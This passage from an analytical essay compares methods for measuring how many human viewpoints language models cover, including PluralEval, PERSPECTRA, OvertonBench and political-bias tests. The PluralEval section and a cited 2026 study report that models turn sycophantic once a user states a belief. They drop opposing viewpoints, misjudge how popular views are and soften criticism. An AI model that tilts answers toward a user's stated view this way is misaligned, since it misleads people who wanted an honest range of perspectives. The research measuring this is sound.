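The effect could be large, because Goodreads reviews vary widely in length. In *What factors influence the popularity of user-generated text in the creative domain?*, Sazzed (2023) analyzed reviews of 100 science fiction books. The most-liked reviews had a median of 18 sentences (standard deviation 23), and the least-liked had a median of 11 (standard deviation 18). In *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora*, Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019) counted about 13 sentences per review in a larger Goodreads sample. Majer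 and colleagues excluded only reviews shorter than 20 characters, so their human reviews can range from a single line to an essay. Wu and colleagues used only human reviews of 300 to 700 words.

Majer and colleagues don't report how long the models' reviews were, but models often write texts of similar length. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared human and GPT-5 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The GPT-5 reviews averaged 3,447 words (standard deviation 258), while the human reviews averaged 454 (standard deviation 230). Relative to their average length, the human reviews varied about seven times as much.

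Personas may even make lengths more uniform. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3's answers to creative writing requests varied less in length with personas than without them. The personas came from the same collection as those in the book-review study.

If k-means partly sorted the human reviews by length, a model whose reviews were all about the same length would fall into one or two groups regardless of the opinions it expressed. The spread of the human reviews is consistent with this: their entropy across the five groups is 0.496 of the maximum, about what a split of 77/12/7/3/1 percent would give. Sorting by length would tend to produce one large group and a few small ones when most reviews are short and some are very long. The same pattern would appear if most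 readers had the same perspective, so the entropy fits both explanations.

Repeating the second clustering with proportions would mostly settle the question and require no new reviews. Until someone does this, the perspective scores are weak evidence that the models' opinions are uniform. The aspect scores don't have this problem, although a model that writes longer reviews has more chances to mention each aspect. Yao dealt with such differences by repeatedly drawing the same number of opinions from each condition and averaging the results.

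### Five groups and unequal samples

The results also depend on the number of groups. Majer and colleagues chose HDBSCAN for the aspects because nobody knows in advance how many a book has, and fixing a number would impose an unnecessary constraint. The same objection applies to the perspectives, where k-means returns five groups whether readers of a book have two perspectives or twenty. With five groups, each group accounts for 20 percentage points, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini with personas (33.8 against 50.4 percent) is less than one group per book. Results for three, ten or twenty groups would show whether the order of the models is stable. The intruder test covered only the aspects, so it doesn't help with this question.

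The human figure comes from a held-out set of 500 reviews per book, while the models wrote 100. The paper says it compares equal numbers of reviews, but doesn't say whether the researchers reduced the human set to 100 for this score. If they didn't, the human reviews were more likely to cover rare groups because the sample was larger.

But this can't explain much of the gap. Under the 77/12/7/3/1 split, 100 randomly chosen human reviews would cover 4.6 of the 5 groups on average, or 92 percent. The best model result is 40 percentage points lower.

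The researchers used 100 reviews because further reviews mostly resembled the earlier ones. Stopping there is a reasonable way to control costs, but this pattern describes typical sentences, and rare remarks could keep appearing well after about 100 reviews.

### What makes personas useful

The gain from personas is the study's most practical result, and other work helps to explain it. Personas have had mixed results on surveys, and *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that how much people's answers vary may explain the differences.

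Yao also tested how much detail a persona needs for free text, by describing the same 20 people in four ways. The simplest description gave only an occupation, and the next added a name, age, race, gender and location. A third, of about 60 words, included education, income, religion and politics, and the longest added a life story of about 150 words. The occupation alone produced most of the gain in variety. Adding the basic demographic facts reduced variety for three of the seven models, perhaps because they pushed the model toward a stereotype. The life stories restored a little variety.

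Having more personas helped more than describing each one in more detail. When Yao divided the 20 people into four groups, 59 to 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. The figure was about 30 percent when comparing two random halves of the answers written without a persona. The answers with life stories contained fewer opinions (204 per question, compared with 338 without a persona), but in samples of equal size they covered 13 to 61 percent more kinds of opinion.

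Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan similarly found that the vocabulary of the answers was about equally varied when they shortened persona descriptions such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager". In creative tasks, *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that personas chosen or generated to be as different from one another as possible could make the answers more creative than random personas did.

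Unlike these three studies, the book-review study can check whether people hold the additional opinions, because every aspect comes from human reviews. Its results suggest that for Gemini and Llama, much of the variety personas add consists of remarks real readers make. The results don't show whether each persona's remarks match those of the people it represents. A review written in the persona of a retired engineer might praise a romance for reasons no retired engineer has given and still count toward coverage.

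### Whether the models had seen such reviews

A model can't be expected to repeat opinions that were missing from its training data, so Majer and colleagues searched DCLM, a collection of web text used to train OLMo 2, for book reviews. They estimate that it contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. They matched these to the Goodreads data and found that DCLM held about 0.82 percent of all reviews of the books it covered. They also estimate that eight other sources, including Amazon, Kirkus Reviews and the *Guardian*, contributed about 300,000 pages with reviews.

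The researchers conclude that the models were trained on enough reviews to reproduce a diverse range of perspectives. The search shows that OLMo 2's training data contained many book reviews, but the evidence is thinner for the 100 books in the study. Only 77 of them appeared among the Goodreads pages, with 612 individual review pages in total, or about eight per book. Other pages held up to 30 reviews of a book each, still far fewer than the 1,000 reviews that define the aspects. When OLMo 2 omits a rare remark about a novel, the remark may not have been in its training data. The search couldn't cover GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 because their training data aren't public.

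### From books to contested questions

A remark in a book review is often a viewpoint, such as "the plot is slow", that other readers reject. But the method treats every sentence as a remark, including plot summaries and notes about where the reviewer bought the book. Yao's stricter method keeps only statements that someone could agree or disagree with.

What reviewers choose to mention may also reflect their habits more than any disagreement over the book. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, found that differences between readers explained 30 percent of the variance in Goodreads ratings and differences between books only 3.5 percent. They examined what 26,699 reviews of fiction mentioned, such as the characters, the author's style or the reader's boredom. Whether a review raised one of these topics was easier to predict from the same person's reviews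 of other books than from other people's reviews of the same book. The strongest habit was writing a summary. A group of reviews that the second clustering identifies as a perspective might therefore consist largely of reviews by people who tend to summarize the plot.

Books are a good place to start because models seldom refuse to review a novel and their developers have little reason to train them to be neutral about one. If a model's reviews still express a narrow range of views, political caution isn't the cause. For the same reason, the scores can't predict how a model will handle immigration or gun control, where it may hedge, decline or present both sides.

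Majer and colleagues present the method as suitable for any subject, but they tested it only on books. Mixing opposite opinions would be a more serious problem on a policy question. Suppose two residents each write two sentences about shops and one about parking, one resident to support car-free streets and the other to oppose them. If each aspect contains both sides, the method gives the two residents exactly the same perspective. Clustering each side's texts separately would prevent this.

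## Checking model answers against claims from online discussions

Comparing the claims in texts, rather than the kinds of remarks they contain, can keep opposite opinions apart. "Car-free streets hurt local shops" takes a side, so a text that argues the reverse doesn't match it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* applies this idea in PluralEval, a method that checks how many of the claims people make in a Reddit thread also appear in a model's answer. In an earlier test, *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (2024), Hayati, Lee and colleagues also measured how much of a set of human opinions a model's free text covered. PluralEval takes its opinions from existing discussions, and its creators used it to study what happens when a user reveals a belief.

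### From a thread to a score

The human reference is WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities. Two of them, AskPolitics and AskEconomics, are for questions about those subjects. In the third, AITA (short for "Am I the Asshole?"), people describe a dispute they were in and ask whether they behaved badly. The method works as follows:

1. It splits each comment into single claims, which the paper calls atomic opinions.
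2. It clusters claims that express the same viewpoint and writes a summary of each cluster.
3. The tested model gets the question and a request for a certain number of opinions, such as ten, in one list.
4. A model judge decides which of the cluster summaries the list expresses.

The paper reports the results as precision (validity) and recall (coverage). Splitting the comments matters because one comment often contains several viewpoints, and a model should get credit for expressing one of them without having to reproduce the others.

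Suppose someone asks on Reddit whether their city should close its main street to cars, and gets four comments.

| Comment | Votes | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Do it. The air is foul and my kids can't cross safely." | 120 | Cleaner air; safer for children |
| "My shop lost customers the last time they tried this." | 45 | Bad for shops |
| "Good for the air, but give disabled drivers a permit." | 30 | Cleaner air; exempt disabled drivers |
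| "Don't. The buses are full already." | 10 | Buses can't cope |

The six claims form five clusters, because two of them are about the air. A model asked for four opinions lists cleaner air, children's safety, harm to shops and rising house prices. Three of its four opinions match a cluster, so validity is 0.75, and they cover three of the five clusters, so coverage is 0.60. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

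Now the user adds, "I think the street should be closed." The model lists cleaner air, children's safety, less noise and busier cafés. Validity falls to 0.50 and coverage to 0.40. The model still covers both clusters that favor closing the street, but it no longer covers the one opposing cluster, out of two, that it covered before. The overall coverage score doesn't show which side lost coverage, so a researcher has to score the two sides separately.

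A list of four opinions can't cover five clusters unless one item contains two claims. Scores therefore depend partly on the list's length relative to the number of clusters, and a low score on a thread with many clusters may be weak evidence about the model.

### What happens when the user states a belief

Researchers call a model sycophantic if its answers match what users seem to want to hear. To test for this, Mundada and colleagues chose threads with enough contradictory viewpoints to make a loss of coverage visible, then compared coverage with and without a statement of the user's belief. When given the belief, the models covered fewer viewpoints, and the missing ones were mainly those that opposed it, even though the prompt asked for a range of opinions. A user who mentions their own opinion while asking what others might think of their behavior is likely to get a list tilted toward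 that opinion.

Two other experiments tested whether models know which viewpoints are popular. Each claim gets the vote score of the comment it appears in, and a cluster's popularity is the sum of its claims' scores. In the example, cleaner air gets 150, children's safety 120, harm to shops 45, the exemption 30 and the buses 10. Models were poor at ranking a thread's clusters from most to least popular, and a stated belief distorted their judgments further.

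In the simpler pairwise test, the model sees two viewpoints from the same thread and picks the more popular one. One was always the thread's most popular cluster, and the other was a random cluster with fewer votes. The average gap was 64.7 votes for AskEconomics, 101.2 for AITA and 144.3 for AskPolitics. A reviewer asked whether some pairs might be nearly tied, for example at 300 votes against 301. In response, the researchers also tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on AITA threads, with both clusters chosen at random but at least ten votes apart. GPT-4.1 was right 77.4 percent of the time without a stated belief and 71.2 percent with one. Guessing would be right half the time, so the belief removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

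This drop is harder to excuse than a lopsided list. A model might leave out opposing views because it takes the user's statement as a hint about what would be useful. But how strangers voted on Reddit is a matter of fact, and one user's opinion has almost no bearing on it.

Mundada and colleagues attribute the effect to training on human preferences. One reviewer suggested testing this explanation directly by comparing open models before and after this training. The researchers left that comparison to later work, so their experiments show the effect without establishing what causes it.

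*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a similar tendency without asking models for lists. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly on AITA posts. The models first judged an action or opinion independently, then replied to the person responsible for it. In the replies, they tended to withhold or soften criticism, and they often granted some merit to opinions they had judged problematic, such as misinformation. Such a reply may well contain more viewpoints than a flat rejection, so sycophancy doesn't always reduce coverage.

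Researchers can also detect sycophancy by asking users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated how closely short policy explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini reflected their own political views. Such ratings can show that a model mirrors its user, but unlike PluralEval, they can't identify the viewpoints the model left out.

### Errors in matching claims

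All of PluralEval's coverage figures depend on the model judge. Reviewers of the version submitted in January 2026 pointed out that nobody had checked the judge, so Mundada and colleagues had two people label 100 answer-viewpoint pairs. The judge agreed with them 80 percent of the time. In most of the errors, it accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a slightly different point.

The judge's 80 percent agreement with the annotators should be compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing, since the sample was balanced between matches and non-matches. If the judge called 50 of the pairs matches and almost all of its 20 errors were among them, nearly 40 percent of those matches were wrong.

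The researchers reply that the judge was equally lenient with every model, so comparisons between models still hold. That is plausible when the models write in similar ways, but vague opinions are easier to match by mistake than specific ones, so leniency could favor a model that writes in generalities. It could also hide part of the effect of a stated belief. If a model replaces "this will hurt shops" with "shops may need time to adjust", a lenient judge might still count the objection as covered, and the measured loss of opposing views would be smaller than the true loss.

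A judge's leniency matters more when near misses are common, and in at least one setting they are very common. For DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues compared models' feedback on 558 proposed regulations with 43,371 distinct claims from the public comments. Between 55 and 63 percent of the models' claims were on the same topic as a real claim but made a point that no commenter had made. If a judge wrongly accepted one in five of these, validity would rise by 11 to 13 percentage points, a large error relative to the measured 18 to 30 percent.

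Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, used separate labels for claims that make the same point and claims that make opposing points about the same thing. It agreed with human labels on 87 percent of 52 pairs. That sample and the one for PluralEval are too small to show which judge was better, but the separate labels let researchers see when a model has addressed someone's concern and taken the other side.

Comparing individual claims can also show which kinds of points are missing from a model's answers. In the same study, 30.4 percent of human claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's. The model mostly recommended changes, and 60.3 percent of its claims were about procedure, compared with 15.7 percent of human claims. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8 percent of human claims and 0.8 percent of the model's.

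### Whether models can tell viewpoints apart

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested directly whether models can count and distinguish viewpoints. They started with Kialo, a debate website where users arrange short arguments for and against a proposition. Kialo's arguments are clearly categorized but don't read like ordinary discussion, so they matched each of 762 Kialo opinions on 100 topics with the five most similar Reddit comments. They had GPT-4o expand each opinion five times, each time in the style of a different comment. This produced 3,810 arguments of about 100 words each.

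GPT-4o wrote the arguments, so they are imitations of Reddit posts. People who checked 100 of them rated their faithfulness to the original opinion at 4.92 out of 5 and their naturalness at 4.42. The Reddit comments themselves were often a poor fit for the topic, with an average relevance rating of 3.31.

The benchmark has three tasks of 500 examples each. In the first, the model reads several arguments run together and counts the distinct opinions. In the second, it matches an argument to one of the topic's original opinions. In the third, it decides whether most of the arguments in a mixed passage are for or against the proposition. The table shows four of the 12 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, beside the human results.

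| | Exact count | Average error in count | Correct opinion | Correct side | Majority stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

The paper's conclusion that people beat every model by a clear margin holds for exact counts, correct opinions and majority stance. However, two models had a smaller average counting error than people did, and one chose the correct side slightly more often.

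#### Counting too many opinions

All 12 models gave wrong answers on 47 of the counting examples, and 71.5 percent of those answers were too high. Models tended to count rewordings of one opinion as separate opinions. One passage, for example, contained eight arguments based on four opinions, and four of the arguments were versions of the complaint that schools force children to conform. A model that clusters claims for a human reference could make the same mistake and split one viewpoint into several clusters.

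But the correct answer is less certain than the scoring implies. People matched it only 44 percent of the time, and GPT-4o often added material from the Reddit comment. One of the arguments about conformity also describes a girl who moved to online school because of bullying, and a reader could reasonably count bullying as a separate opinion.

#### Choosing the wrong opinion

Some matching errors resemble the lenient ones in PluralEval. One argument is that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also helps local communities. The expected match is "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts", but the argument also supports "Trophy hunting benefits local communities", which is on the list too. PluralEval avoids this forced choice because its judge can mark a text as expressing several viewpoints.

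Nie and colleagues write that models rarely confuse opposite sides, but their figures support this only for some models, not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed the correct opinion 25.2 percent of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases it also failed to choose the correct side. A judge that made this mistake would credit a model with a viewpoint the model had argued against, which is worse than being too lenient.

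Concessions probably cause some of this confusion. All 12 models misjudged the majority stance of 34 passages, and 20 of these contained arguments that concede a point to one side before supporting the other. For instance, some passages on legalizing cannabis mentioned health risks before arguing that legalization would reduce imprisonment and end the black market. Models often labeled these passages as opposed to legalization.

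In the test on regulations, Spangher and colleagues found that models also argued both sides of the same point 18 percent of the time. Before counting matches, researchers have to decide whether "some shops may suffer, but the benefits are greater" covers the shopkeeper's view or only mentions it. Today's leading models may make fewer of these errors than the older ones in PERSPECTRA, but even a better judge would need a rule for concessions.

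### What a cluster counts

PluralEval's reviewers also worried that two clusters might contain the same viewpoint in different words, such as "this is morally right" and "this is socially acceptable". Mundada and colleagues reply that human annotators preferred their clusters to those of another leading method 65.5 percent of the time. This suggests that their method separates viewpoints better, but it doesn't show how many duplicates remain. Duplicates can raise or lower the score. In the thread about the main street, the model's first list would cover four of six clusters (0.67) if there were two clusters on cleaner air, but three of six (0.50) if there were two on crowded buses.

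Another reviewer objected that the coverage score doesn't account for how common a viewpoint is, although the Overton window depends on public support. Mundada and colleagues answer that research on language models now uses "Overton pluralism" to mean unweighted coverage, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted version. This is a fair answer about the definition, but the definition also requires viewpoints to be reasonable, and it remains unclear whether every cluster in a Reddit thread meets that requirement.

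In PluralEval, the model gives a single answer containing a list of opinions. A third reviewer thought the researchers had pooled several answers, when a user normally sees only one. The coverage scores are comparable to what a user would see after asking for ten opinions. But most people with a question such as whether they were wrong to skip a wedding don't ask for ten, and the answer they get may contain far fewer. The researchers consider testing ordinary single answers a useful extension.

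Requesting a fixed number of opinions prevents a model from raising its coverage by writing more. In the test on regulations, GPT-5's coverage rose from 37.8 to 60.4 percent when the researchers pooled its answers from seven personas, such as a labor union or an industry group. Its validity rose only from 18.1 to 20.3 percent. Most of the gain in coverage came from the larger number of claims, since models with personas generally produced three to six times as many.

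### Reddit users and their votes

Reddit's users don't resemble the general public. One reviewer noted that they are disproportionately male and that the site leans ideologically, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. A model that omits a viewpoint common on Reddit may still cover what most people think. A model could also cover a whole thread and miss the views of people who seldom post there. The method would work with any collection of discussions.

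Votes are an even rougher guide to opinion. People may vote for a comment because it is funny or informative, and a vote for the whole comment counts toward every claim in it. In the example, children's safety gets 120 votes even if most of those voters cared only about the air. The same person can also vote for several comments in one cluster, so the total may count some people more than once.

Reddit's scores subtract downvotes from upvotes, which is a particular problem for contested views. A claim with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes scores 20, the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. A model that ranked the first claim higher could be right about how many people agree with it and still lose points. Poor results on the ranking task are therefore weak evidence that a model misjudges public opinion. The evidence for the effect of a stated belief is stronger, because the votes are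 the same in both conditions.

The reviewers' most basic objection was that nobody had shown that people find answers with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues reply that annotators would have to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge an answer's coverage. That makes it hard to rate a whole answer, but people can judge whether an answer represents their own view without knowing anyone else's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built their benchmark on such judgments.

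## Asking people whether a model's answer represents their view

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism with OvertonBench, a benchmark that combines free-form answers from models with a sample of people that resembles the American public. Such a sample is the main strength of survey probes. The people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it, so the main results don't depend on a model judge matching claims correctly.

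### From ratings to a score

The benchmark has 60 questions that facts alone can't settle. Fifteen are about American political issues, such as gun control and student debt, and come from Model Slant, a study of political slant. The other 45, such as "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?", come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries asked chatbots.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person received three random questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

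1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models in random order and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, most of them by other participants.

A clustering program groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as a viewpoint. The method is adapted from Polis, an online platform for public consultations. The program chooses the number of groups separately for each question and compares two people only on statements both voted on. This step doesn't use demographics, so an old Republican and a young Democrat can share a viewpoint.

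A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it rate the model's answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the two scores with the question about carbon emissions. Of 60 people, 49 wanted strict rules, 3 wanted rules balanced against the economy, and 8 wanted no regulation. The answer from o4-mini satisfied only the first group, so its plain score was 1/3 = 0.33 and its weighted score was 49/60 = 0.82. Llama 4 Maverick's answer satisfied only the second group, so its plain score was also 0.33, but its weighted score was 3/60 = 0.05.

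In the earlier gun-control example, o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, for a plain score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66. The other seven models scored zero because no group's average rating of their answers reached 4. Those answers may still have reflected some of the viewpoints, since an average of 3.9 counts the same as an average of 1.

### What the eight models scored

All eight models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025. The scores in the table include a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

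| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
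| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The average score is 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. If the models are pooled, so that a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight answers satisfies its holders, the score rises to 0.687, or 0.768 weighted. Almost a third of the viewpoints on an average question still have no satisfactory answer from any model.

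A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, and every model tested beat that. A model that covered only the largest viewpoint on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, and only slightly, so the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier. But a large group's average is less noisy than one person's rating, and this alone makes small groups easier to cover when an answer is mediocre. Suppose everyone is equally likely to give a 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the expected average is 3.5. A viewpoint with one holder counts as covered whenever that person gives a 4 or 5, which happens half the time. A viewpoint with 40 holders almost never counts as covered, because their average is usually close to 3.5.

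The ranking depends heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the others DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini had the highest score overall. Over all 60 questions, most of the models' scores are too close to rank them. Gemma 3 was significantly below average on both scores, and DeepSeek V3 was significantly above average only on the weighted score.

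Every model also scored lower on the political questions. The researchers link this to the number of viewpoints, which averaged 9.6 on political questions and 7.1 on the others. But a question's number of viewpoints correlated only weakly with the models' coverage (−0.17 on average), so other differences between the two sets of questions probably matter more.

### Viewpoints with a single holder

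With about 60 people per question and seven to ten viewpoints, some groups are tiny. The question about firing government workers produced 19 viewpoints, and the published shares imply that 59 people answered it. The answer from o4-mini covered four of these viewpoints, which had 42 holders in total. The remaining 15 had only 17 holders, so at least 13 of them were held by just one person each. The model's plain score was 0.21 and its weighted score was 0.71.

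The full results for the carbon example list four viewpoints instead of three, and the shares imply that one person held the fourth. Including that person lowers o4-mini's plain score from 0.33 to 0.25.

Someone who fits no group may hold a real minority view, or may have misread a few statements. Under the usual definition of Overton pluralism, an answer can count as reasonable if many people agree with it, but one person in 60 is weak evidence of that. The sample is also too small to find most rare views. A view that 1 percent of Americans hold has a 55 percent chance of being absent from a random group of 60. The weighted score is less sensitive to both problems, but covering minority views raises it only slightly, and covering them is much of the reason for measuring Overton pluralism.

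The researchers checked the groups against how members voted on one another's statements. People approved of 85 percent of statements from their own group and disapproved of 6 percent. For statements from outside their group, the figures were 49 and 38 percent. The groups were based on these same votes, so some of this large gap was inevitable. The average was 0.38 on a standard measure of how well clusters separate, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers read this as moderate separation, with some overlap between similar viewpoints.

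Sparse voting makes the groups less certain. If everyone voted on a random ten of 60 statements, two people would on average have voted on fewer than two of the same statements. The real overlap was uneven because the earliest participants voted on a set of prepared statements. A language model wrote the prepared statements for the nonpolitical questions.

The short written views also limit the clustering. In 300 characters a person can state a position and perhaps one or two reasons, so people who agree for different reasons may end up in one group. Their ratings of the models' answers don't have this limit, because people can also compare an answer with beliefs they had no room to write down.

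All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English. Many of the PRISM questions, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age, would probably divide people differently in other countries. OvertonBench also measures only coverage, although Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well. Inventing viewpoints therefore doesn't lower a model's score unless the additions make people feel less well represented.

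### Whether any answer could score 1

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose a cutoff of 4 and repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models stayed the same. Further down, the order was less stable than the researchers suggest when they call it highly robust. Over all 60 questions, about 5 of the 28 pairs of models typically changed places on the plain score.

Varying the cutoff between 3.6 and 4.0 is also a weak test. For a viewpoint with one or two holders, every cutoff in that range gives the same result, because one person's rating is a whole number and the average of two is a multiple of one half. Testing a cutoff of 3 or 4.5 would have been more informative.

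It is unclear whether an answer could realistically score 1.0, because the study tested models' ordinary answers, not answers written to include every viewpoint. A larger experiment, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives some indication. In it, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, with wording taken from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval from people on each side, on a scale from 0 to 1.

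| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

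On this scale, 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4 out of 5. Answers written entirely from one side's perspective averaged only about that with people on that side, at 0.74 for conservatives and 0.75 for liberals. The balanced answer, at about 3.7 out of 5, would have fallen short of 4 with both groups. These ratings measure approval, but participants also rated whether an answer included their own view, and the two ratings were strongly correlated. An answer that represents every viewpoint fairly could therefore score zero on OvertonBench, so the gap between 0.39 and 1 probably overstates how much the models leave out.

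Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even if the additions make it longer or reduce another group's approval. This is true of the score as defined, but not as OvertonBench measures it. If adding a paragraph for the other side lowers a group's average rating from 4.1 to 3.9, the group's viewpoint no longer counts as covered. The ratings partly measure whether people like the answer as a whole, not just whether it contains their view.

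### Neutrality and pluralism

The study that supplied the political questions, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), asked people which way answers leaned rather than whether the answers represented their views. In it, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

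Seven models and 15 questions appear in both studies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and the OvertonScore, so the models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted. They see a possible trade-off between neutrality and coverage.

Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off between pluralism and lack of slant. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.41 among seven items runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the result is compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for more pluralistic models to be less slanted. The researchers' rank correlations are weaker. One of them implies that the more pluralistic model was more slanted in 13 of the 21 pairs and less slanted in the other 8.

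They suggest that the correlation arises because people may see an answer with several perspectives as more biased. It could also arise because an answer that takes the majority's side can look slanted and still outscore a cautious one, without containing more viewpoints. The model o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore on these questions and ranked second for slant. On carbon emissions, it scored by arguing for strict rules, which satisfied the largest group, while the answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied no group.

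Neutrality and pluralism are different properties, however strongly they correlate. A neutral answer can leave out most viewpoints. An answer that explains all three positions on car-free streets is pluralistic, but it is slanted if it spends most of its length on the benefits of expansion.

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the balanced answer contained both sides' arguments, and the two sides' approval of it differed by only 0.01 on average. The gap was just as small for Grok's usual answers, but both sides approved of them less. On some issues, some people approved of the balanced answer less than of an answer written from their own perspective. On abortion, for example, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower. The experiment considered only two sides per issue, so it can't show whether an answer with six viewpoints would do as well.

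#### Developers' own tests

AI companies test their models' free-form text mainly for political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. A grader model checks the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or amplifying the user's slant. The fault closest to a lack of pluralism is "asymmetric coverage", emphasizing one perspective where several are legitimate. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than earlier models.

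Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Its main measure, even-handedness, compares the quality of the two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 66 percent. A model can score well by writing equally strong one-sided essays for both sides, which is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism. A separate measure records whether a reply acknowledges opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 46 percent of the time. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies the same approach to prompts in different languages.

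Neither test compares the answers with viewpoints collected from people. Stray and colleagues criticize such tests for reducing every issue to a liberal-conservative scale and for leaving out human ratings. They also call the methods opaque, which is less fair to Anthropic because it published its prompts and grading instructions.

### Predicting the ratings

Repeating the human study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts each person's rating of an answer. The prompt contains the person's written view and their ratings of the other seven models' answers to the same question. The researchers tested it only on the 15 political questions because predicting all the ratings would have cost too much.

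The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction, without reading anything, gave an average error of 0.70. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing how generously someone rates answers in general. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did differ slightly by party.

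The paper's main evidence for the automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the results. Seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in each comparison, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

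The published scores show that the reported correlation means little. If the replaced model were given the average score of the other seven instead of a predicted one, the same procedure would still give a correlation of about 0.91. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores alone gives a correlation with the human ranking of only 0.26. The largest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came seventh in the human ratings and first in the predictions.

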